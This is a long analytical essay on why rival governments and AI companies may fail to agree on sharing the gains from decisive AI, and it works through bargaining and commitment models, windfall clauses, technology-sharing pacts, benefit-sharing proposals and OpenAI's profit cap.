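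People's considered wishes may also conflict. Arbital predicts that they would agree on the most important matters, such as not letting an AI kill everyone, and would leave matters like pizza toppings to individuals. But the division of resources is also important, and people may never agree on it. The commenter expects abundance to satisfy those who only want a happy, normal life. But many others have wishes about the world as a whole, and those wishes compete for resources.

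One way to handle such conflicts is Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates for different views bargain with one another. In its original form, each delegate has a chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in this, which Yudkowsky acknowledged in a 2023 note on the Arbital page. Suppose that 1% of delegates truly want everyone else to suffer, and that the others value a good future at 1 and this suffering at −100. For the others, a failure to agree is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. They would give up almost everything to avoid it, so the 1% could claim nearly all the resources. Side A benefited from its cruelty under Nash's formula in the unequal race for the same reason.

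Arbital suggests resolving a conflict between two people's wishes by looking for something that one likes and the other doesn't mind, then tossing a coin if necessary. That may be good enough for choosing a drink, but two governments would care about the odds. Choosing between even odds, odds based on population and odds based on power would bring back the dispute that the AI was supposed to settle.

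## Why might rivals fail to agree, and does racing make agreement harder?

Two governments could share an idea of fairness, prefer many of the same deals to racing, and still race. Political scientists have several explanations for such failures, most of which come from research on why countries fight wars when a settlement would leave both better off.

### Bargain first, enforce later

Rivals have to choose an agreement before they can keep it. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models these as two stages. First, two states argue over two possible deals, and each state prefers a different one. Every year without a deal leaves both worse off, and the standoff ends when one state accepts the deal it likes less. The states then carry out the deal in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each can gain by cheating until the other notices, after which neither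 cooperates again.

Both stages depend on the states' discount rate, *r*, which is lower for states that care more about the future.

A state will keep a deal if its rival would notice cheating within

ln[(*a* + *c*)/(*a* − *s*)] / *r* years,

where *a* is what cheating earns per year, *c* is the yearly cost of not cooperating, and *s* is the state's yearly payoff from the deal. At a lower *r*, a deal can survive slower detection. A state with a small share has less to lose by cheating, which makes unequal deals harder to enforce.

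Patience has the opposite effect on the bargaining. If the deals divide a benefit of 1 a year, and the better deal gives a state *D* more than the worse one, the standoff lasts on average

*D* / [*r*(1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *D*)] years.

In the table, the side that outlasts the other gets the whole benefit, each side loses 5 a year without a deal, and a side that cheats gains 50 a year.

| Discount rate | Average standoff | Chance of a deal within a year | Slowest detection the deal can survive |
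|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 63% | 0.95 years |
| 5% | 2 years | 39% | 1.9 years |
| 2% | 5 years | 18% | 4.8 years |
| 1% | 10 years | 10% | 9.5 years |

The first row is Fearon's own example. As states become more patient, they hold out longer because they expect to enjoy the better terms for longer, while another year of waiting is no worse for them than before.

A division of the gains from decisive AI could last indefinitely, so rivals have reason to hold out for a better share. If the states in this example did not discount the future at all, the average standoff would last one eleventh as long as the deal itself. A 20-year deal would take about 1.8 years to settle on average, and a 1,000-year deal about 91 years. The shorter standoff is another reason to limit a deal to 20 years, as Forethought suggests.

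An AI race could end long before a 91-year negotiation. Suppose two patient, evenly matched governments are arguing over whether to split 100 units 60–40 or 40–60, and racing carries a 40% risk of destroying everything. Racing is worth 30 units to each. Each would gain 20 units by outlasting its rival, but would end up only 10 units below the worse deal if the race ended before either gave way. If we add the end of the race to the model, there is an even chance that the race will finish before they agree. That chance falls to one in three if the risk of destruction is 60%. The length of the race doesn't change these chances, because a shorter race also makes both sides give way sooner.

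These governments could agree on 50–50. Fearon acknowledges that real negotiators can usually offer compromises, and that in many models that allow them, fully informed states settle immediately. The figures above also come from the equilibria with the longest delays. But long standoffs can still occur when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because holding out is a way to look strong.

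The early Cold War provides some evidence of holding out for a better deal. In a June 1955 memo, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output", and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. An American government that expects China to remain short of chips could reason the same way. Another scholar, Matthew Evangelista, concluded that most American officials preferred an arms race to any deal they could imagine. Fearon replies that Dulles and President Eisenhower thought the race was costly but expected to outlast the Soviets. The memo supports Fearon's reading, but it gives only one official's view, and Fearon offers the case only as a preliminary test.

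Negotiations may also fail to start because neither side thinks it could enforce a deal. Serious arms talks began in the early 1960s over a test ban that each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. Reconnaissance satellites then made it possible to bargain over missiles.

A firm deadline can end a standoff. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the main concessions came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority expired. The arrival of decisive AI would also be a deadline, but nobody knows the date, so each side can tell itself it has time to hold out longer.

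### Hidden capabilities

In his 1995 article on war, Fearon argues that rational states may fail to settle because each has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives the example of Soviet aircraft that reportedly flew over a military parade, circled back out of sight and flew over again to make the fleet look larger. AI is easier to hide than aircraft because outsiders can't see what a data center is running. Hiding it will become easier still if companies keep their best models for internal use.

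Suppose Washington doesn't know whether China has a 20% or a 40% chance of winning the race, and considers the two equally likely. Both governments value resources in proportion to their amount, and racing carries a 10% risk of disaster. A weak China would accept 18% of the gains, but a strong one would insist on 36%. If Washington offers 36%, it is sure of a deal and keeps 64%. If it offers 18%, a weak China accepts and Washington keeps 82%, but a strong China refuses and Washington faces a race worth 54% to it. The low offer is therefore worth 68% on average, so Washington prefers it even though it leads to a race half the time.

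China can't prove that it is strong by saying so, because it would say the same if it were weak. Showing its best models might prove it, but *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that opening AI projects to inspection could also teach a rival how to build more capable systems.

### A prize that only one side can hold

Rivals can't divide dominance itself, but they could draw lots for it. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that an indivisible prize is therefore never the real obstacle to a deal.

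Suppose the United States has a 70% chance of winning a race and China has a 30% chance. If racing carries a 20% risk of disaster, the United States has a 56% chance of a safe victory and China has a 24% chance. The two countries could instead hold a lottery with the same odds as the race, which would raise their chances to 70% and 30%, provided that building the AI without a race was safe.

A draw could settle who benefits, but the rivals would still need a way to bind the loser to the result. The loser would have to stand aside while its rival built the system that would dominate it, and it could restart its own project instead. Powell compares this with arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court anyway.

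### Fear of the other side's gains

A state may also refuse a beneficial deal because it expects its rival to use the gains against it. For example, a research agreement might raise American output from 100 to 150 and Chinese output from 60 to 120. Both countries would gain, but Chinese output would rise from 60% to 80% of American output. Washington might fear that a stronger China would later demand concessions.

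Fearon argues that the fear of relative gains is another commitment problem, since it would disappear if China could bind itself not to exploit its new strength. This fear is different from caring about status for its own sake. The countries could also share the gains so that their relative strength stayed the same. If China passed on about 19 units, outputs would be 169 and 101, and both countries would be much better off than before.

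So relative gains can block a deal only if something prevents this adjustment. The sides may be unable to agree on the size of the payment, or they may be unable to predict which gains will turn into power and prefer to avoid the risk. The second problem seems likely with AI, because a system that is good at general scientific research may also help to design weapons.

Fearon finds little evidence that governments feared military threats or economic extortion in the trade disputes that scholars have used to illustrate the problem. AI gives governments more reason to fear both. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) think that the United States and China share an interest in humanity's survival but diverge over relative gains and the distribution of power.

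### When the winner is too strong to hold to a deal

Suppose China lets the United States build decisive AI first, in return for a large share of the gains. Without this deal, China could contest the outcome by racing or sabotage. It would have a 40% chance of winning, but the contest would destroy 20% of the gains, so contesting would be worth 32% of the original gains to China.

Once the United States has the AI, its chance of winning such a contest rises from 60% to 99%. Even if a contest still destroyed 20% of everything, the United States could expect to get about 79% by force, so a promise to settle for less would not be credible. Because that leaves China at most 21%, China does better by contesting the outcome now. If the AI let the United States impose its will with almost no destruction, the most it could credibly promise China would fall to about 1%.

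The United States could pay only a small part of the promised share in advance. In Forethought's example, each country has only 10 units today, while 32% of the future gains would be about 3,200 units. Nearly all the gains would arrive after the United States had become too strong for others to hold it to its word.

Powell derives a general condition for this kind of failure. For patient states, it comes to

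(rise in one side's chance of winning) × (1 − *d*) > *d*,

where *d* is the fraction that fighting destroys. When *d* is 20%, peaceful deals fail if one side's chance of winning is about to jump by more than 25 percentage points. The jump in this example is 39 points. If the American chance rose only from 60% to 80%, the United States could credibly leave China up to 36%, and China would accept. A slower shift is also easier to settle, because the declining side can collect more while it is still strong.

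The threat of retaliation, which enforces deals in Fearon's 1998 model, would not enforce a deal over decisive AI. It works only if the victim can still hurt the cheater, and a state with decisive AI could cheat once and leave its victim unable to retaliate. Fearon describes the same problem in civil wars, where a faction that seizes the government may permanently weaken everyone who could punish it.

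Sincere intentions don't solve the problem either. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that leaders get replaced, and that power may change the ones who stay. A country could try to prove its goodwill by making a large sacrifice now. But an aggressive country would make the same sacrifice to avoid an attack before its AI was ready, so the sacrifice would prove little.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence. Disempowerment here means either that the Communist Party has lost power or that China is no longer a great power. If Chinese leaders expect this, an American promise of generous treatment will not reassure them much. They might reasonably be less pessimistic if they doubt that superintelligence would be decisive,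 or if they expect to catch up.

### A laboratory test

*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested whether people reject deals because they expect to be weaker later. The 72 participants, student volunteers from one university, played in anonymous pairs. In each round, player A proposed how to divide one point, worth $1, and player B accepted or refused.

If B refused, each player lost 0.2 points and a lottery decided which of them got the full point in that round and every later round. Both players knew from the start that A's chance of winning the lottery was 30% in the first round and 70% in any later round. After each round, the game had a 30% chance of continuing for half the participants and a 70% chance for the others.

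When the chance of continuing was 70%, B should have refused any first offer, even the full point. Fighting immediately was worth an average of 2.13 points to B, while accepting the full point was worth only 1.56, because A would become strong in the second round and could then offer as little as 0.24 points a round. When the chance of continuing was 30%, future rounds mattered less, and B should have accepted any first offer of at least 0.73 points.

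Participants went through the full set of partners twice. The table shows how often B refused the first offer on the second time through.

| First offers included | 30% chance of continuing | 70% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51% | 63% |
| At least 0.5 | 45% | 61% |
| At least 0.7 | 35% | 61% |

The differences are in the predicted direction but much smaller than the theory implies. In the short games, A should have offered enough to make refusals rare, but A's average offer of 0.63 was too little. The overall difference of 12 percentage points was not significant at the usual 5% level, even with a one-sided test (*p* = 0.08). The difference for offers of at least 0.7 was highly significant. The first time through, overall refusal rates were almost the same, at 55% and 54%, so the participants seem to have needed experience to see the problem.

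The experiment makes it more plausible that people refuse good offers when they expect to lose bargaining power. It also isolates a different effect of a long future from the one in Fearon's 1998 model, where patient states hold out for good terms because those terms would last. B fights in the experiment because its weakness would last. Both effects could arise when rivals divide the gains from AI.

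Unlike the students, governments can negotiate over the speed of the shift in power, for example by agreeing to slow the stronger side's AI project. The experiment therefore tests what happens when power is certain to shift, rather than whether rivals could agree to prevent it.

### Does racing undermine agreement?

Racing during the talks can improve what a side expects to get if they fail. Suppose two evenly matched, risk-neutral governments would each get 50 units from a deal today, and failed talks would bring a 20% risk of disaster. If one sprints and raises its odds of winning the race to 60%, the middle of the bargaining zone moves to 58–42. Suppose also that each side's sprint adds a 5% risk of disaster before they can sign. A side that sprints alone can then expect about 55 units and its rival about 40. If both sprint, their odds stay even and each can expect about 45. Each does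 better by sprinting whatever the other does, but both end up with less than if neither had sprinted, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. An early pause in development while talks continue would help both, if they could monitor it.

This effect is strongest when speeding up can change who is likely to win the race. If neither side can gain on the other, speeding up adds danger without getting either side better terms in an agreement.

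Racing can also prevent a deal through secrecy. In the earlier example, Washington thought China's chance of winning was either 20% or 40%, and it should make the generous offer if the risk of disaster is above about 17%. If both countries then hid their work, Washington might know only that China's chance was either 10% or 50%. The average would still be 30%, but Washington should now make the low offer unless the risk is above about 29%. At a 20% risk, the added secrecy alone would turn a certain deal into an even chance of a race.

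Racing also makes a sudden shift in power more likely, and the commitment problem depends on such shifts. Governments that dislike risk also have less to gain from a deal if one side pulls far ahead, as the earlier surplus calculations showed. Brundage and Werner warn that if Beijing saw American AI as a threat to the party's rule, it might concentrate its AI industry in a national champion or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan.

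Racing might make agreement easier by giving the laggard bargaining power. If China had no hope of winning, a selfish American government would have no reason to offer it anything. With a 30% chance of winning and a 20% risk of disaster, China can insist on 24% of the gains. This power comes from being able to race, though, which doesn't require racing at full speed. China could, for example, build data centers and train researchers while holding back its most dangerous experiments. But if a few months of restraint would leave it too far behind for that capacity to be useful, it has to keep racing to keep its bargaining power.

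Staying ready to race is also expensive. Powell shows that states may choose to fight if they would lose less by fighting than by deterring an attack forever. Similarly, two governments might prefer a decisive race to decades of paying for projects they have agreed not to finish.

Danger gives both sides a reason to settle. In Fearon's example with a 10% discount rate, doubling the yearly loss from having no deal halves the average length of a standoff, from one year to six months. Danger can also ease the commitment problem. If fighting destroys 20% of everything, a deal can survive a jump of 25 percentage points in one side's chance of winning. If fighting destroys 30%, a deal can survive a jump of about 43 points. This assumes that fighting would remain just as destructive for a side once it had decisive AI.

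Danger helps rivals agree only if a deal would reduce it and both governments recognise it. If only one government recognises the danger, that government will be in a greater hurry to settle and will probably get worse terms. Fearon finds that the side with less to lose without a deal holds out longer. Governments therefore have a reason to appear less worried about catastrophe than they are, and racing is a convincing way to do that.

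A period of racing might also reveal which state can better withstand it. In a version of Fearon's model where each state knows only its own losses from having no deal, and the discount rate is 10%, a state that loses 1.2 a year is willing to hold out for 11 years, while one that loses 1.5 will hold out for only about 4. Each side learns about its rival by seeing how long the other holds out. This is a slow way to learn when decisive AI may be only a few years away, and inspections could provide some of the same information with less danger.

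Progress in AI could make agreements easier to keep. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced systems might help monitor arms control and allow countries to make binding commitments. The forum essay expresses hope for better lie detection, although a test of today's leaders can't reveal what their successors will want. Such tools would have to exist, and both sides would have to trust them, before either gained a decisive lead.

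Racing is therefore most likely to help agreement when the rivals are close, can see each other's progress, and both fear a disaster that a deal would make less likely. The United States and China meet these conditions only in part. Their best models are months apart, but the American advantage in chips gives Washington a reason to hold out and Beijing a reason to worry about its future position. Each can roughly measure the other's data centers but not the models inside them. As long as either government takes the danger lightly, more racing will probably make a deal harder.

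## Can a promise to share the gains slow the race?

Rivals might make a race safer by promising to share the gains, because losing would then be less bad. The promise helps only if each rival would value the share it receives after losing and believes that the winner will keep the promise.

### The windfall clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies adopt a *windfall clause*, a promise to give away a set share of any extremely large profits they later earn from AI. A company that never earned such profits would owe nothing. The proposal was originally meant to distribute the benefits of AI more fairly. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack asked whether the clause would also make companies more careful.

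In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams give up more safety for speed when enmity, *e*, is high. With the clause added, each firm also pledges a share of the prize, τ, to good causes. The "donation enmity", *d*, measures how much the firms dislike the recipients. A firm values a donated dollar as much as one it keeps if *d* is 0, and no more than one lost in a disaster if *d* is 1.

When the race ends safely, the two sides receive

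winner: 1 − τ*d*

loser: (1 − τ)(1 − *e*) + τ(1 − *d*).

The winner is better off by (1 − τ)*e*. Dividing this by the winner's payoff puts it back on the scale where winning is worth 1, and gives the new enmity:

*e* × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

Suppose enmity is 1, the firms pledge half the prize, and *d* is 0.2. The winner keeps 0.5 and values the donation at 0.4, for a total of 0.9. The loser also values the donation at 0.4. Winning is worth 0.5 more than losing, which is 56% of the winner's total, so the pledge lowers enmity from 1 to 0.56.

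If *d* is 1, the fraction equals 1 for any pledge short of the whole prize. The winner then gives money away without making defeat more bearable for the loser, and the pledge leaves enmity unchanged.

Disagreement about who should benefit therefore enters the model through *d*. Two companies that can't agree on each other's shares may both value cancer research, so a pledge to fund it would have a low *d*. But if half the money goes to causes a company values fully and half to causes it considers worthless, *d* is 0.5.

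### How much does a pledge help?

The table shows the result for two firms that know each other's capabilities, with μ = 1 and an enmity of 1 before any pledge. The figures were calculated from the paper's formulas. In this case the average risk of disaster is *e* − *e*²/3, where *e* is the enmity that remains after the pledge.

| Share pledged | Dislike of recipients, *d* | Remaining enmity | Risk of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
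|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 67% | 0.17 |
| Half | 0.2 | 0.56 | 45% | 0.36 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.67 | 52% | 0.24 |
| Half | 0.8 | 0.83 | 60% | 0.14 |
| All | 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |
| All | 0.8 | 0 | 0% | 0.20 |

If firms like the recipients, a pledge to share half the gains makes the race much safer and more than doubles each firm's expected payoff. If the firms dislike the recipients (*d* = 0.8), the same pledge lowers the risk only from 67% to 60% and reduces each firm's expected payoff from 0.17 to 0.14, so both do better by refusing to pledge.

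Firms would still accept a full pledge. A firm that gives away the whole prize gets 0.2 whether it or its rival wins, so neither firm has any reason to cut safety. A certain 0.2 is better than the 0.17 they can expect from a dangerous race. Firms would refuse any pledge below about 93%. Halving the pledge as a compromise could therefore turn an offer they would accept into one they would reject, so a weak clause is not always an easy first step towards a strong one.

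Firms will also accept recipients they like less when the race is more dangerous. In this example, they accept a full pledge if *d* is below 0.83. With five firms instead of two, the limit is 0.97. In a milder race with two firms, μ = 2 and an enmity of 0.5, it is about 0.42. Bova and colleagues warn against making a race more dangerous to encourage firms to sign, because everyone would be worse off if the negotiations then failed.

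The model's assumptions are favourable to a pledge, because firms cut safety only to win the prize and full precautions remove all danger. In Gan's model, companies have other reasons to hurry, and a 12% risk of catastrophe remains even without a contest. Companies also need investors, who would be unlikely to fund a race in which the winner gave everything away.

### Who has to sign?

A firm might hope to avoid signing the clause and still enjoy the safety that its rivals' pledges bring. To prevent this, Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only when every competitor has signed. Each firm then compares a race in which everyone has pledged with one in which nobody has.

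The formulas can also cover a pledge by one firm, and the effect depends on which firm makes it. When capabilities are public, the runner-up's enmity limits how careful the leader can be. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader can reach a safety level of only 0.2 without a pledge. If the leader alone pledges half the prize to causes with a *d* of 0.2, it can raise its safety level to 0.33. Its own expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.3, even though it has given away half the prize. If only the runner-up pledges, nothing changes, because it isn't going to win.

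A leader can therefore have a selfish reason to make a generous promise even if its rivals don't. But if its lead is already so large that it can take full precautions, a pledge would cost it money without making the race any safer.

### Will they keep their word?

A firm might regret signing once it learns that it is ahead. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw, but their formulas support this only if the firms like the recipients fairly well. Suppose two firms make a full pledge before they know their capabilities, with μ = 1 and an enmity of 1. The leader would prefer to cancel if its lead were larger than 1 − *d*. That happens 4% of the time when *d* is 0.2, 25% when it is 0.5, and 64% when it is 0.8.

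Firms that sign after learning their capabilities can choose a smaller pledge to suit the gap between them. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level without a pledge is 0.4. If *d* is 0.5, a 75% pledge is just enough to make full safety stable. The pledge raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.63 and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.5. The drawback of waiting is that the firms keep racing in the meantime.

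The larger problem is that the winner might not pay once the race is over. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a company with a windfall might have enough power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Bova and colleagues assume that the winner pays. If both firms see only an even chance of payment, a full pledge has the same effect as a half pledge. With well-liked recipients, the risk of disaster is then 45% instead of zero. With disliked recipients (*d* = 0.8), the firms need to be about 93% sure of payment before a full pledge is worth signing.

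Bova and colleagues reply that firms have a strong incentive to find a way to commit themselves, because they have so much to gain from a believable clause. But that incentive doesn't show that a way exists. Courts might be enough to hold companies in one country to the clause, as long as the winner's lead falls short of a decisive strategic advantage, but there is no such court for states.

### Trading technology for restraint

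States can sometimes uphold an agreement without a court to enforce it if each side keeps the power to punish the other. In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model such a pact, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops pursuing one particular technology in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building weapons. According to the paper, the pact can work even when the leader can't credibly promise to pay the laggard to stay out.

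A hypothetical example shows why payments can fail. Suppose China is two years behind the United States and could no longer catch up from four years behind. The United States offers to pay China for each year it stays out of the race. Each idle year adds a year to the gap, so after two years the United States could stop paying without risking a Chinese challenge. China can foresee this and would start racing in the second year, while it still had a chance. The United States, expecting that, would not pay in the second year. China then has no reason to stay out in the first year either, so the deal never starts. Paying everything at the start doesn't help, because China could take the money and race anyway.

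Suppose the United States instead hands over each discovery two years after making it. The gap stays at two years, so China is as able to resume the race in the tenth year as in the first, and the United States has as much to lose by cheating in either year. The pact avoids the sudden shift in power that makes promises worthless in Powell's theory of war.

*The IAEA Solution* finds that when the rewards for being first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that winning is worth 100 to either side. If the technology were shared, China would gain 25 and the United States would lose 15 from its reduced advantage. If China raced, it would gain a net 5 from its research, apart from any chance of winning, and the United States would lose 5 from China's accidents.

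| China's chance of winning a race | China's value from racing | American loss if China races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 10 | The United States refuses to share |
| 15% | 20 | 20 | Both accept the pact |
| 40% | 45 | 45 | China refuses to stop |

China accepts the pact if racing is worth less than 25 to it, and the United States accepts if it would lose more than 15 from a Chinese challenge. Both conditions hold only when China's chance of winning is between 10% and 20%. If that chance is 5%, China would race because the benefits of its research cover the resources it puts in, and the United States would rather face that weak challenge than give its technology away.

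It is hard to say whether the gap between the United States and China is in the range where a promise to share the gains could slow the race. China is only months behind in model quality, so if that matters most, it may think its chances of winning are too good to give up. If computing capacity matters most, the American lead may be so large that Washington sees no need to offer China a share in return for restraint.

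*The IAEA Solution* also finds that neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly. Each would lose a continuing benefit if the other became suspicious and ended the pact, which discourages cheating even when detection is uncertain.

The pact has a serious limit when the prize is decisive AI, because the leader has no reason to keep sharing after building it. In exchange for giving up its chance of winning, the laggard gets 20 years of useful technology if decisive AI is 20 years away, but only three if it is three years away. The pact might have appealed to China when decisive AI seemed remote, but it becomes less attractive as decisive AI gets closer.

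### What should the leader share?

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three kinds of *benefit sharing*. A country or company can share the resources for building AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. It can share access to finished systems, through applications, a paid connection to the model or a copy that anyone can download. Or it can share the money, through cash transfers, company shares or a global fund.

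These options differ in how much they help a rival to race and in whether the giver can take them back.

| What the leader shares | Does it help the laggard build AI? | Can the leader take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, directly | Not easily |
| Cloud computing | Yes, while access lasts | At any time |
| Use of a model through the owner's servers | To some extent | At any time |
| A downloadable copy of a model | Yes | No |
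| Cash paid now | Yes, if it can buy chips or talent | No |
| A share of future profits | Not before the profits arrive | Yes, by breaking the promise |

The ways of sharing AI that are safest for the leader are the least reassuring to the laggard. The owner can adjust or withdraw cloud access, so a country that gave up its own AI projects in return for it would depend on the owner to keep providing it. Dennis and colleagues note that a country that has planned around shared benefits can end up more vulnerable than before if the provider withdraws them. Chips and downloadable models are harder to take back, but they also help the recipient start racing again.

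The 2013 model gives a rough test of whether sharing makes a race safer. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level in the model is the gap divided by enmity, so a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6 give a safety level of 0.5. If the leader gives away enough chips to halve the gap, enmity must also halve, to 0.3, to keep safety at 0.5. If the gift reduces enmity only to 0.45, safety falls to 0.33 and a disaster becomes more likely. A believable promise of future profits can lower enmity without changing the gap, which would raise safety.

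Dennis and colleagues also worry that sharing certain technologies could improve the laggard's chances so much that it joins a race it would otherwise have avoided. Help with catching up could also lead a cautious laggard to use a risky technology, as in the model from *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

Some technology reduces the danger without improving either side's position much. The United States shares data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions. Dennis and colleagues suggest that AI tools for cyberdefence or detecting disease outbreaks could be useful in the same way. Sharing them would make the world safer but would hardly change how much a government wanted to win.

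### Sharing as a tool of American policy

A government could also offer benefits to countries that agree to its terms. Dennis and colleagues describe a bargain modelled on Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology. The United States would offer AI technology to countries that accepted safety standards and agreed not to spread dangerous models. If the United States became dominant, it might also offer its competitors restricted and conditional benefits, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe.

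Actual programmes to share AI's benefits have mostly targeted countries outside the race. In 2024 the United States promised $100 million to expand AI access and skills in developing countries. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China made shared benefits a basic principle and promised to help poorer countries with infrastructure. Trump administration officials have presented spreading American AI abroad as a way to counter rivals' influence. The main rivals have shared less with each other. In January 2025 ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were unavailable in China, and American export controls are meant to keep China from getting advanced chips.

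Sharing of this kind can spread the gains widely without slowing the race. A data center in Kenya doesn't make an American victory less alarming to Beijing, and if the data center strengthens an American alliance, it may make that victory more alarming.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect benefit sharing on its present course to concentrate power further in the United States and China, because the poorer countries receiving the benefits have to choose a supplier and then depend on it. They also point to a poor record in other fields, such as medical research, where countries that supply genetic material often don't receive a fair share of the resulting products. They suggest that countries with large markets, such as India, could use their bargaining power to demand better terms, including the means to build their own systems.

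Poorer countries may not gain from peace between the rivals either. *Trump, U.S.-China competition, and the future of technology transfer* (2025) argues that a lasting "grand bargain" between Washington and Beijing could reduce both sides' incentive to trade technology for political support. Some countries now have two suppliers competing for their support, and a settlement that made the race safer could leave them with less access to technology.

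If the United States offers to reward countries for stopping advanced AI projects, it also gives countries without such a project a reason to start one. Rewarding only countries that already had a project on a fixed past date would avoid this, but it would exclude those that had shown restraint from the beginning.

### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

Goldstein and Salib propose eliminating the gap by merging two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a joint laboratory called "OpenSeek". Both governments would direct their AI investment to it, and each would get its own version of every model and about half the computing power for running them.

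They reject two simpler ideas, giving up advanced AI and exchanging models. Disarmament worked for nuclear weapons partly because countries could spend the savings on something more useful, but giving up advanced AI would also mean giving up its medical and economic benefits. The countries could instead promise to send each other copies of their best models, but either could secretly build a better model and share an inferior one. The joint laboratory is meant to solve this by being the best in the world, so that a country with access to its models knows they are the best available.

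The idea therefore depends on the laboratory staying ahead of its rivals. If an American company or a secret Chinese project overtook it, the old suspicion would return. Goldstein and Salib think the highest pay, the best colleagues and the most computing power would keep it ahead. The two governments would then have to outspend several very rich American companies or hold them back. The United States would also have to share its main advantage, computing power, with China, which it has been trying to stop from getting chips.

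Speeding up the laggard is a deliberate part of this plan. But if the partnership breaks down, the two countries would start a race from almost the same point, which is the most dangerous kind of race in the 2013 model when capabilities are public.

Goldstein and Salib published the proposal in April 2025, and it remains only a proposal. Its advantage over most promises to share is that countries wouldn't have to wait for a winner to pay, because each would already hold its own copies and computing power.

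### A fee on cooperation

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a scheme that needs no government. Laboratories could gain by pooling computing power, data or designs, but they seldom do because it is costly to find a suitable partner, settle who owns the results and check that the other side complies. An independent intermediary would arrange these deals, charge a fee for each one and spend the money on alignment research.

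Each deal speeds up AI, so the fee should equal the expected harm from the speedup. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. Suppose a deal brings a powerful system forward by two months, each month adds half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The deal adds one percentage point of risk, so the fee would be 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion.

The research is meant to close Tan's "suicide region", in which states deploy AI at an expected loss because they think a rival will otherwise do it. In Kapelko's version of that model, the region disappears once

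(1 − π)*D* ≤ *IS*/(1 − 2*S*),

where π is the probability that the AI works as intended, *D* is the harm if it fails, *I* is the cost of deploying it and *S* is the loser's share. In the earlier example, deployment costs 8 and a failure does 100 in harm. If the loser gets 5% of the value, the AI must be at least 99.6% likely to work before the region disappears. If the loser gets 40%, 84% is enough. A generous split therefore reduces how much safety research the world needs before it escapes this trap.

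The scheme fails if the research it funds also makes AI more capable. Kapelko calculates a critical level for this overlap between safety and capability research, above which no number of deals is enough for safety to win the race against capability. In a stricter version of the calculation, even a small overlap makes a very large number of deals harmful. Kapelko proposes funding only projects with low measured overlap, but concedes that researchers still lack an agreed way to judge this for some kinds of work.

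The fee also becomes a problem when the possible harm is very large. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the fee in the example rises to $1 trillion, which is probably more than any deal is worth to the companies. They would then make no deals, leaving the intermediary with no money for research. A lower fee would bring in money but would no longer cover the harm. Kapelko assumes that the gains from cooperation comfortably exceed the fee, which becomes less plausible as the imagined catastrophe gets worse. The scheme exists only as a theoretical model, and it does not settle who should own the final prize.

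### OpenAI's two promises

OpenAI has made two promises that resemble these ideas. It capped its investors' returns and pledged to help a rival if that rival was about to succeed.

Under the cap, OpenAI's nonprofit parent had a right to all profits above a set limit. OpenAI ended this arrangement when it restructured in 2025. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, the nonprofit previously held about 2% of the company plus the right to profits above the cap. It now holds 26%, and a warrant of unspecified value has replaced that right. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* reports that OpenAI puts the nonprofit's endowment at about $130 billion, but notes that such figures are estimates because the company's shares don't trade publicly.

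The new arrangement gives the nonprofit more if OpenAI is moderately successful and less if it wins the race. Suppose the old cap had limited investors to $1 trillion in total. If the company earned $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $20 billion under the old terms and would receive $260 billion under the new ones. If the company earned $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $9 trillion under the old terms and would receive $2.6 trillion plus the value of the warrant under the new ones.

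Rivals take risks to win the very large outcome, so that is the outcome that matters for the race. In the two-firm example with well-liked recipients (*d* = 0.2), the risk of disaster is 12% if both firms pledge 90% of the prize and 58% if both pledge 26%. But even the old cap could reduce a rival's risk-taking only if the rival valued what OpenAI's nonprofit would do with the money.

The nonprofit keeps some control. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) described the nonprofit's sole power to appoint the company's directors, its power to remove them, and its authority to oversee safety decisions. The restructuring also requires those directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding on safety and security. These rules may affect how carefully OpenAI races, but they don't guarantee its rivals any share of the gains.

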